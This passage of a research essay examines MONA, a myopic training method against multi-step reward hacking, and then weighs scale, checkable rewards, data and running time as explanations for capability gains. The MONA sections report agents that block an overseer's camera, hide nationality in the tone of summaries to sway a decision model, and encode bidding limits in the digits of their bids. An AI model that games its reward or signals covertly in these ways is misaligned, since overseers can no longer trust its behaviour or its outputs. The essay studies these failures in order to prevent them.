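Farquhar and colleagues also varied the training horizon and the quality of the approval. With noisier approval, fully myopic agents behaved as intended less consistently, but agents trained with some longer horizons still performed well without hacking. With no approval at all, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, because only the final push is rewarded. When the team made the camera harder to block, agents could train with longer horizons before they began to hack. A developer could use this to choose a horizon long enough for useful plans and too short for harmful ones, but would need to know how long the harmful plans are.

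### Whether anyone wanted the lost reward

MONA scored lower on the training reward in all three settings, but the reward it missed came from behaviour the designers didn't want. If success means doing what they intended, myopic training raised the success rate in the camera setting from 7.7% to 99.9%, a gain of about 92 percentage points.

This result depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because the team built each one so that the strategy that earned the most reward was a bad one. Suppose the loan data had contained a record of past repayments, which a bank may reasonably use, and the starting model tended to leave it out of its summaries. Ordinary training would have taught the model to include the record, because that would have improved later decisions. The MONA agent would not have learned this, because the only feedback on its summaries was the monitor's penalty. The same gap of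 0.6 would then have been a loss of capability, at least until the overseer started rewarding summaries that mentioned repayments.

In a fourth experiment, the myopic agents did as well as agents given ordinary long-horizon training, because the ordinary training failed to find a better strategy. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more than the other did in half of them. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at a very low price, and the team expected ordinary training to find this arrangement. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding their spending limits in the digits of their bids, but settled on bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The team suspects problems with its training setup.

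### Approval based on outcomes

Letting approval depend on what happens next is an obvious way to make it more accurate, but when Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans, the agent quickly learned to hide nationality in the tone again. They gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model, let the copy make the decision and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The agent received no reward from its own later step, but it could earn the same reward by influencing the copy's decision.

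The paper describes a range of ways to give approval. At one end, the overseer approves only steps that they could follow up themselves. In the middle, approval relies on predictions of how well the agent would do. At the other end, the whole task is played out and the result is rewarded, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval that depends more on outcomes should generally bring higher observed reward but less safety. Even a prediction market could be unsafe, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without telling anyone why.

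This restriction makes MONA harder to use than its simple credit rule suggests. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all work on process rewards for long tasks aims to score steps without paying people to label them. MONA rules out methods that work backwards from results, and these are some of the cheapest sources of detailed feedback.

### An overseer that has to learn

The camera experiment used an overseer with perfect knowledge of the task. Heath replaced that overseer with two simple classifiers trained on sample attempts. One predicted the chance of intended behaviour and the other predicted the chance of a hack. The agent's reward for each move was the first prediction minus the second.

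In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Its average return was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering until the 50-move limit. An agent this incompetent has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

The drop of 88 points isn't a good estimate of how much imperfect approval reduces performance either. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, while the original runs took about a million, and he ran most of his configurations only once. More training might have produced a competent agent or a hacking one. His second classifier also had to learn from attempts marked as hacks, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise them. Heath left the outcome-based forms of approval for later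 work, so the loan experiment remains the main evidence about them.

### Why companies have not adopted it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected it to earn less observed reward almost by definition because, unlike ordinary training, it doesn't maximise that reward. They also doubted that a MONA agent could learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. They advised trying closer monitoring first, as long as developers could still notice and fix most reward hacking.

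A commenter on their post asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah replied that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind, so "you probably don't want to use MONA". As a Google DeepMind employee, he declined to speculate about companies' reasons. But he added that he could suggest ways for any leading AI company to serve its own goals better, including its capability goals.

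These remarks weaken the revealed-preference argument considerably. Even if MONA sacrificed no useful capability, a company would have had good reason to ignore it in 2025, because it protected against a problem the company didn't yet have. The company would also have seen its training scores fall, and could have mistaken the loss of reward hacks for a loss of skill. Suppose companies would ignore MONA with 95% probability if it sacrificed a lot of real capability, and with 85% probability if it sacrificed none. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then, on learning that companies ignored MONA, raise their probability that it sacrifices a lot to only about 53%.

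Companies' neglect of myopic training may become better evidence about its cost as reward hacking grows more common. In the June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that models now do a lot of reward hacking as a result of reinforcement learning. Shah didn't dispute this, and said it was natural to expect models to learn to take chances to hack within the length of their training episodes. If multi-step hacks start to damage commercial products and companies still avoid myopic training after trying it seriously, a high cost will become a more likely explanation for the neglect.

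### Longer tasks

Both language-model settings had two steps per episode, and the grid world had at most 50 simple moves, while Alibaba's agents go through hundreds of exchanges over several hours. Errors in approval can build up more over longer episodes, as the 2eH limit on the loss rises from 4e over two steps to 600e over 300. The experiments therefore can't show how much capability MONA would lose on work that takes hours.

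The team tried more realistic tasks but, according to Shah, was held back because ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning was very hard to get working on language models at the time. He expected this to have become easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects. Heath's grid-world study appears to be the only published test of MONA from 2026, and it is smaller than the original.

Shah was fairly optimistic that a longer version would produce a usable agent. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step and then clicking the correct link. The agent might waste some clicks but would still book the table. This argument works for errors the agent can undo. Shah took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

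Oversight could also require a lot of compute. The same commenter imagined an agent that takes a trillion small actions in training and writes about ten trillion tokens, with AI judges spending 10,000 tokens on each action. The judges would then write a thousand times as much as the agent. Shah thought ordinary human or AI ratings would be enough for weak agents, and suggested grouping perhaps 100 such actions into each step. If the judges still spent 10,000 tokens per step, they would write only ten times as much as the agent. But larger steps leave more room for hacks within a step, which limits how much compute a developer can save this way.

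A longer test could start inexpensively with the kernel-writing run that Baronio and colleagues left out, which would use a discount factor of 0. A team could add an overseer's rating of how promising each draft looked, then compare the resulting agent with one trained on the same scores and ratings at a discount factor of 0.4.

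## Scale, checkable rewards, data and test-time compute as rival explanations

Without a matched myopic model at large scale, the next best way to estimate what the longer training horizon contributed is to subtract the gains that other changes can explain. Between 2024 and 2026, developers also improved pretraining, rewarded models using automatic checks, collected longer examples of work and let models run for longer. A developer committed to myopic training could do much of this too, so the resulting gains don't count as performance lost to myopic training. The estimate is only approximate because some of the changes work better in combination.

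### Scale

A better base model makes fewer mistakes at each step and succeeds more often, so outcome rewards have more successes to reinforce. Larger pretraining runs could therefore let models complete longer tasks, regardless of the training horizon.

Developers measure the quality of pretraining by the loss, the average of −ln p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 8 means the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Developers measure both on the base model, so later reinforcement learning can't change them.

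In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and argued that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss fell over time at both companies, so any comparison between a 2024 model and a 2026 model mixes the effects of better pretraining and longer episodes.

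Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable, and worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That worry only makes sense if reinforcement learning can partly make up for weaker pretraining. Pachocki's word "harnessing" is also consistent with this, since a company may have used only a fraction of what its base model learned.

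The best estimate of the split comes from open-weight models, whose base versions anyone can test. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted

capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date,

where capability is the model's score on Epoch AI's index. The coefficient c shows how fast scores rose among models with equally good pretraining. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other data.

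Roughly half of the progress is therefore left for everything after pretraining, which includes one-turn reinforcement learning, training over many turns, better examples for fine-tuning, answers copied from rivals' models and longer reasoning at test time. If training over many turns accounted for a third of that half, it would account for about a sixth of total progress. Ivanov also doubts that the estimate transfers well to the leading closed models, whose developers may spend a different share of their effort on later training.

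Epoch AI's figures for the frontier as a whole leave a similar amount unexplained. It found that after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the top score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. But it dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Either the estimated date is a little early, or something other than public reasoning models started the acceleration.

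Google DeepMind has credited scale more openly than most developers. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis' index of about ten capability tests, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google attributed the model's above-trend result to more compute and organisational investment.

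Google was addressing whether AI-driven research caused the gains, and this attribution counts against that explanation. It is little evidence about the training horizon, because "more compute" can mean larger pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both, and organisational investment could include building long training tasks. Artificial Analysis thought that fewer hallucinations and stronger agentic capabilities drove the gains, and long-horizon training could well have helped strengthen the agentic capabilities. Google's account also seems to have shifted. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in a late November interview, Google's AI chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's progress.

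### Checkable rewards

Developers began lengthening episodes at about the same time as they began relying on verifiable rewards. Unit tests and known answers are easy to apply and harder to game than a model trained on people's opinions. DeepSeek, for example, trained on such rewards for far longer than on its learned helpfulness scores, which its model had begun to exploit. Better rewards could therefore have produced much of the improvement without longer episodes.

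To tell the effect of checkable rewards from the effect of a longer horizon, we need examples of training with each kind of reward at each horizon. Three of the four combinations are common. The fourth, long-horizon training on work that no program can check, is much rarer, but two projects have tried it.

*CollabLLM* (2025) trains a chat model to make replies that help later in the conversation. For each possible reply, the method simulates how the conversation might continue and then scores the whole conversation by how well it served the user's goal. The reply's reward is

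E[R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated future, given the goal)],

where R* is the score for the whole conversation and the average runs over the simulated futures. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter without naming the job. A finished letter may look like the more helpful reply, but asking about the job leads to a better letter two turns later, so the question earns more.

This counts as long-horizon training because later turns, though simulated, add to the reply's reward. It also has the weakness that outcome-based approval had in the MONA loan experiment, because a model could learn to write replies that influence the simulated user in ways its designers would reject.

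The second project is commercial. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an agent for office work in finance, law, consulting and operations, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning to the open model GLM-5.3 Flash. The agent produces documents such as due-diligence memos. An AI judge decides whether each document meets each criterion on a list written for that task, and the weighted results make up the reward.

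Writing the criteria is the hard part. In one task, a document must tell a board that it can approve a forecast now but needs a lawyer's clearance before publishing it. A criterion that requires a particular phrase would reject good answers worded differently, while one that requires only "a useful forecast update" would accept answers that leave out the lawyer. The company's criterion requires the document to separate the decision to approve the forecast from the decision to publish it.

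The company reports that training raised scores on all six benchmarks it tried, by an average of 4.1 points, while the agent wrote 6.5% fewer tokens, so the gain doesn't come from longer answers. But a detailed rubric turns an open-ended document into a series of small checks, which makes the reward more like a unit test than the label "non-verifiable" suggests.

| | Reward a program can check | Reward that needs judgment |
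|---|---|---|
| One turn | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: correct final answers raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% | InstructGPT: contractors preferred its replies to those of a far larger model |
| Many turns | Golubev and colleagues' agent: reinforcement learning on passing tests raised its success rate from about 20% to 39% | *CollabLLM*: score for a simulated conversation; Paper Instruments: rubric for office work, 4.1 points gained on average |

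The studies in the four cells used different base models and tests, so the difference between the rows doesn't isolate the effect of more turns, and we can't tell whether that effect depends on a checkable reward. They do show that reinforcement learning can work in every cell and that a checkable reward can produce a very large gain in a single turn. METR's finding that models lag on tasks requiring judgment also fits the view that the quality of the reward matters a great deal.

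The kernel-writing experiment comes closer to a fair comparison because both models trained on the same checkable reward. One-turn training produced 56% of the gain in the best kernel's speed, so the longer horizon could have added at most the remaining 44%.

On long tasks, however, the two explanations are hard to separate. A myopic developer can run the test suite after every edit and reward the result, but early reading and planning don't immediately change which tests pass. Getting the full value of a checkable reward therefore requires a long training horizon, unless an overseer can rate the early work directly.

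### Long examples without long-horizon reward

Models might also have improved because developers collected better records of long tasks. Imitation makes it possible to study the effect of such records separately. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a teacher's attempt through an update of the form

w × Σ ∇ ln π(a_t | h_t),

where a_t is the teacher's action at step t, h_t is everything that came before it, and the sum runs over the steps of the attempt. Each term makes one action more likely in one situation. If w is 1 for every attempt, the first action gets the same credit whether the attempt ends well or badly. The model sees long tasks, but no distant reward affects what it learns.

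Outcome reward makes w depend on the final score. So does fine-tuning only on successful attempts, which sets w to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. How cleanly an imitation study isolates the effect of the data therefore depends on how the team selected its examples.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) created 1,535 tasks for agents working at a computer's command line. After drafting each task, their system had a separate agent attempt it to check whether the main part of the task was already done in the setup. If a task was meant to require writing a core function that the files already contained, the system rebuilt it. The system then extended tasks with new requirements that depended on earlier results.

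A strong teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made two attempts at each task, and the team kept 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts. The teacher had passed only half of a random sample of 100 tasks, so roughly 1,300 of the kept attempts must have been failures, and selection by final result can't explain much of what the student learned. This makes the study a fairly clean test of training on long examples without long-horizon reward.

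The attempts averaged 52.8 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for nine other collections. After fine-tuning on them, a 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model improved from 46.8% to 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It also improved from 5.5% to 17.2% on a test of business automation and from 20.5% to 31.8% on a test combining several kinds of customer service. Two larger Alibaba models gained 13 and 15 points on Terminal-Bench.

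Another team had fine-tuned the same 27-billion-parameter model on 327,200 attempts from a collection called RST. That model scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 55.8% for the model trained on longer attempts. If the RST attempts were as long as the ones Zou and colleagues sampled from RST's tasks, the lower-scoring model was trained on over 20 times as many turns in total. The collections also differed in task quality, so length may not explain the difference in scores. Some of the higher-scoring model's gain probably came from a capable teacher rather than from long examples, since it also improved on competition mathematics.

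Cutting examples at different lengths isolates the effect of length better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* found that an agent trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each example solved 29 tasks, while one trained on the first 16,000 solved 26 and took longer to train. The team then trained an agent on short openings first and added only the continuations to which it already assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised successful attempts from 110 to 126, and using half of the long examples still gave 122. Longer examples help up to a point, but the choice of examples seems to matter more.

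*AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used imitation, but its examples carry more information about the final result. The team built tasks from code repositories and programming contests. In each task, an agent can submit a solution, see its score and try again. A teacher worked for hours on each task, making hundreds of tool calls. The team kept an attempt only if its best submission scored well, so w depended on the outcome.

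Within each attempt, the model learned only from steps that made progress, such as diagnosing a failure or changing strategy. Failed experiments stayed in the text as context so the model could learn how to continue after them. *AREX* (2026), an earlier paper from the same project, also stressed identifying the decisions that matter in a long attempt. Deciding which steps made progress can require knowing what happened next, so this training is myopic in form but draws on hindsight. A developer who wanted the safety benefits of myopia would have to check whether the selection could favour attempts that hacked the score. The team discarded attempts that broke the rules, for instance by reconstructing hidden answers, but any violations the filter missed would have stayed in the training data.

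A third approach lets the student act for itself while a teacher rates each step. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, trained models from scratch in invented worlds of alchemy, farming and electronics, where they could control everything the models had seen. In one common version of this method, the credit for a token is

ln q − ln p,

where q is the probability the teacher gives to the token the student chose and p is the student's own. If the student picked a token with a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have picked it with 0.8, the credit is +1.39. If the figures are 0.5 and 0.1, it is −1.61. Nothing that happens later changes these numbers.

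The researchers compared step-by-step feedback from an ideal teacher with GRPO, which rewards the final outcome. The step-by-step feedback worked over a wider range of conditions, especially when tasks were long and the model's earlier training data were poor. Outcome reward pushed the model in both right and wrong directions. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of credit assignment, and it favours the myopic kind, step-by-step feedback, on long tasks.

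The condition about the teacher is demanding. When the teacher relied on different knowledge from the student's, copying the teacher could damage what the student already knew without replacing it. Men and colleagues also found that models that had practised only single skills struggled to combine them, while a small amount of long-task data in pretraining helped substantially. This again suggests that the benefit comes from practice on long tasks rather than from distant reward.

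Together with Hu and colleagues' kitchen experiment, these results suggest that a developer with a good teacher can get much of the gain on long tasks without long-horizon credit. The longer horizon may matter most where no teacher exists, as DeepSeek's small-model comparison also suggested. The leading developers can't copy a stronger model, so their long examples have to come from people, from search or from models that earlier reinforcement learning made capable. Better data may therefore explain less of their progress than it does for the companies behind them, where it may explain most of it.

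### Longer running time

A model that works for longer can check its answer, try a second approach and recover from mistakes. Toby Ord attributes much of the recent improvement to this extra working time. He argues that reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at a given length of reasoning, but that much of its benefit comes from getting the model to use far more reasoning. A company pays for training once and for running time on every task, so he expects this kind of progress to slow when longer runs become too expensive.

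Ryan Greenblatt replied that running costs can rise because a model needs more computation for the same task or because it is doing larger tasks. Suppose a model spends $3 on a job that takes a person one hour, and its successor spends $30 on a job that takes ten hours. The cost per hour of human work hasn't changed, so the successor's longer time horizon didn't come from the kind of extra spending that worries Ord. If the successor instead spends $30 on a one-hour job that its predecessor failed, the improvement did come from that kind of spending. A rise in tokens per task therefore doesn't by itself show that running time caused the improvement.

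Models with equal scores can also use different amounts of test-time compute. Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index but generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. If both models had been limited to 27,000 tokens per task, Argon might well have scored lower. Token counts measure compute only roughly, because larger models use more compute per token.

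Neither Ord nor Greenblatt was measuring the training horizon, and running time is available to myopic models too. What matters for the cost of myopia is whether a myopically trained model could make good use of it. *AREX-2* offers a simple way to think about this. If an agent keeps revising its work, its total improvement is roughly

average gain per productive round × number of productive rounds.

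An agent that gains two points a round but runs out of ideas after three rounds improves by six points, even if it has time for a hundred rounds. Training that keeps it productive for twelve rounds adds 18 points if the limit is twelve rounds, but nothing if the limit is three. The 18-point gain therefore requires both the training and the longer running time.

The kernel experiment shows such an interaction. For the same number of kernels, generating them in eight-turn attempts instead of separately raised the best speed by 0.11 for the base model, 0.15 for the model trained on single turns and 0.45 for the model trained on four turns. The gain from working sequentially was therefore three times as large after multi-turn training as after single-turn training, though practice at working over several turns may explain this as easily as giving earlier turns credit for later results.

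Models trained by imitation also learned to use more of the time available, which a longer time limit alone doesn't ensure. In one of Zou and colleagues' case studies, the agent had twelve hours to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from several views. Without fine-tuning, the model stopped after 12.1 minutes, based on its score on a test it had designed itself. The fine-tuned model identified that this kind of test could miss surfaces visible from only one view, kept improving its method and finished with a hidden score 27% higher.

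AREX-2 kept improving for all five hours on a set of 188 programming problems, scoring 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro levelled off at 44.7 after two hours. On a web-research test where it received no feedback on whether its answers were right, AREX-2 rose from 64.8% with 47 turns per question to 84.0% with 143. An earlier model from the same project, with more than four times as many parameters, was over 12 points behind at about 140 turns. The models compared have different base models, so the differences may not come from training alone.

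The team also measured how much training, running time and written guidance contributed. It calls the written guidance "skills": short documents placed in the agent's context, some with general advice on machine learning and some with background for the task. The team used MLE-bench Lite, which measures how often an agent wins a medal in machine-learning competitions.

| Model | Guidance | Rounds | Medal rate |
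|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Fewer | 28.8% |
| Base | General | Fewer | 41.2% |
| Base | General and task-specific | More | 68.2% |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | Fewer | 75.8% |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | More | 81.8% |

Guidance and extra rounds raised the medal rate by 39.4 points without any training. Training then added 13.6 points, about a quarter of the total gain. A developer who compared only the first and last rows could easily have credited training with all 53 points.

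The table doesn't quite show that training made extra rounds more useful. AREX-2 gained 6.0 points from them, but nobody tested the base model with full guidance and fewer rounds. If the base model would have scored 66% in that test, the extra rounds added only 2.2 points and training nearly tripled the gain, but if it would have scored 60%, they added 8.2 points and training slightly reduced the gain. The benchmark contains only 22 competitions, so six points is little more than one medal.

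After accounting for running time, it is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement the training horizon explains, but the imitation results reduce that uncertainty somewhat. Models can learn to use hours of extra time without reinforcement learning on their own long attempts. It is still unknown whether they could learn this from examples not selected by outcome and from a teacher that had never received outcome reward.

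### An experiment to separate them

A team could vary all of these factors in one experiment. It would start with two base models from the same family, one with much more pretraining, and fine-tune copies of each on either short or long examples. Each copy would then go through reinforcement learning on the same long tasks, with either a test suite or an AI judge scoring every step. Later scores would count towards earlier actions in only half of the runs.

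Those four choices, with two options each, give 16 training runs. The team would test every finished model with both a short and a long time limit, which needs no further training. The runs would form eight pairs of models that differ only in their training horizon, and the average gap in success rate within the pairs would be the performance lost to myopic training at each time limit. The individual gaps would be as informative as the average. If the gap were wide for models trained on judged scores and narrow for those trained on test scores, for example, poor feedback would be the likely cause. If it appeared only at the longer time limit, models would be learning from long-horizon credit how to use their running time.

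If Alibaba's flagship run cost $232,000, as estimated earlier, 16 runs of that size would cost about $3.7 million and occupy the same machines for 50 days. Doing each run three times would cost about $11 million and take 150 days. The eight runs with an AI judge would also need about 59 million ratings, assuming 300 turns per attempt. These costs would be large for a university but small next to the $1 billion that one company has discussed spending on training environments.

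Tuning would add to the expense, because each kind of training may need its own learning rate, batch size and number of attempts. Settings that unfairly favor one kind could decide the result, as a single setting did in DeepSeek's test of PPO.

No developer has published such an experiment at frontier scale, and expense is probably not the main reason. A company wants the combination that works best, and it can find a good one without knowing how much each ingredient contributes. Half of the runs would train models that its staff expect to be worse. The results would also help competitors decide where to invest. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its perplexity figures, which reveal much less. Academic teams would have good reason to publish, but few have the computing power.
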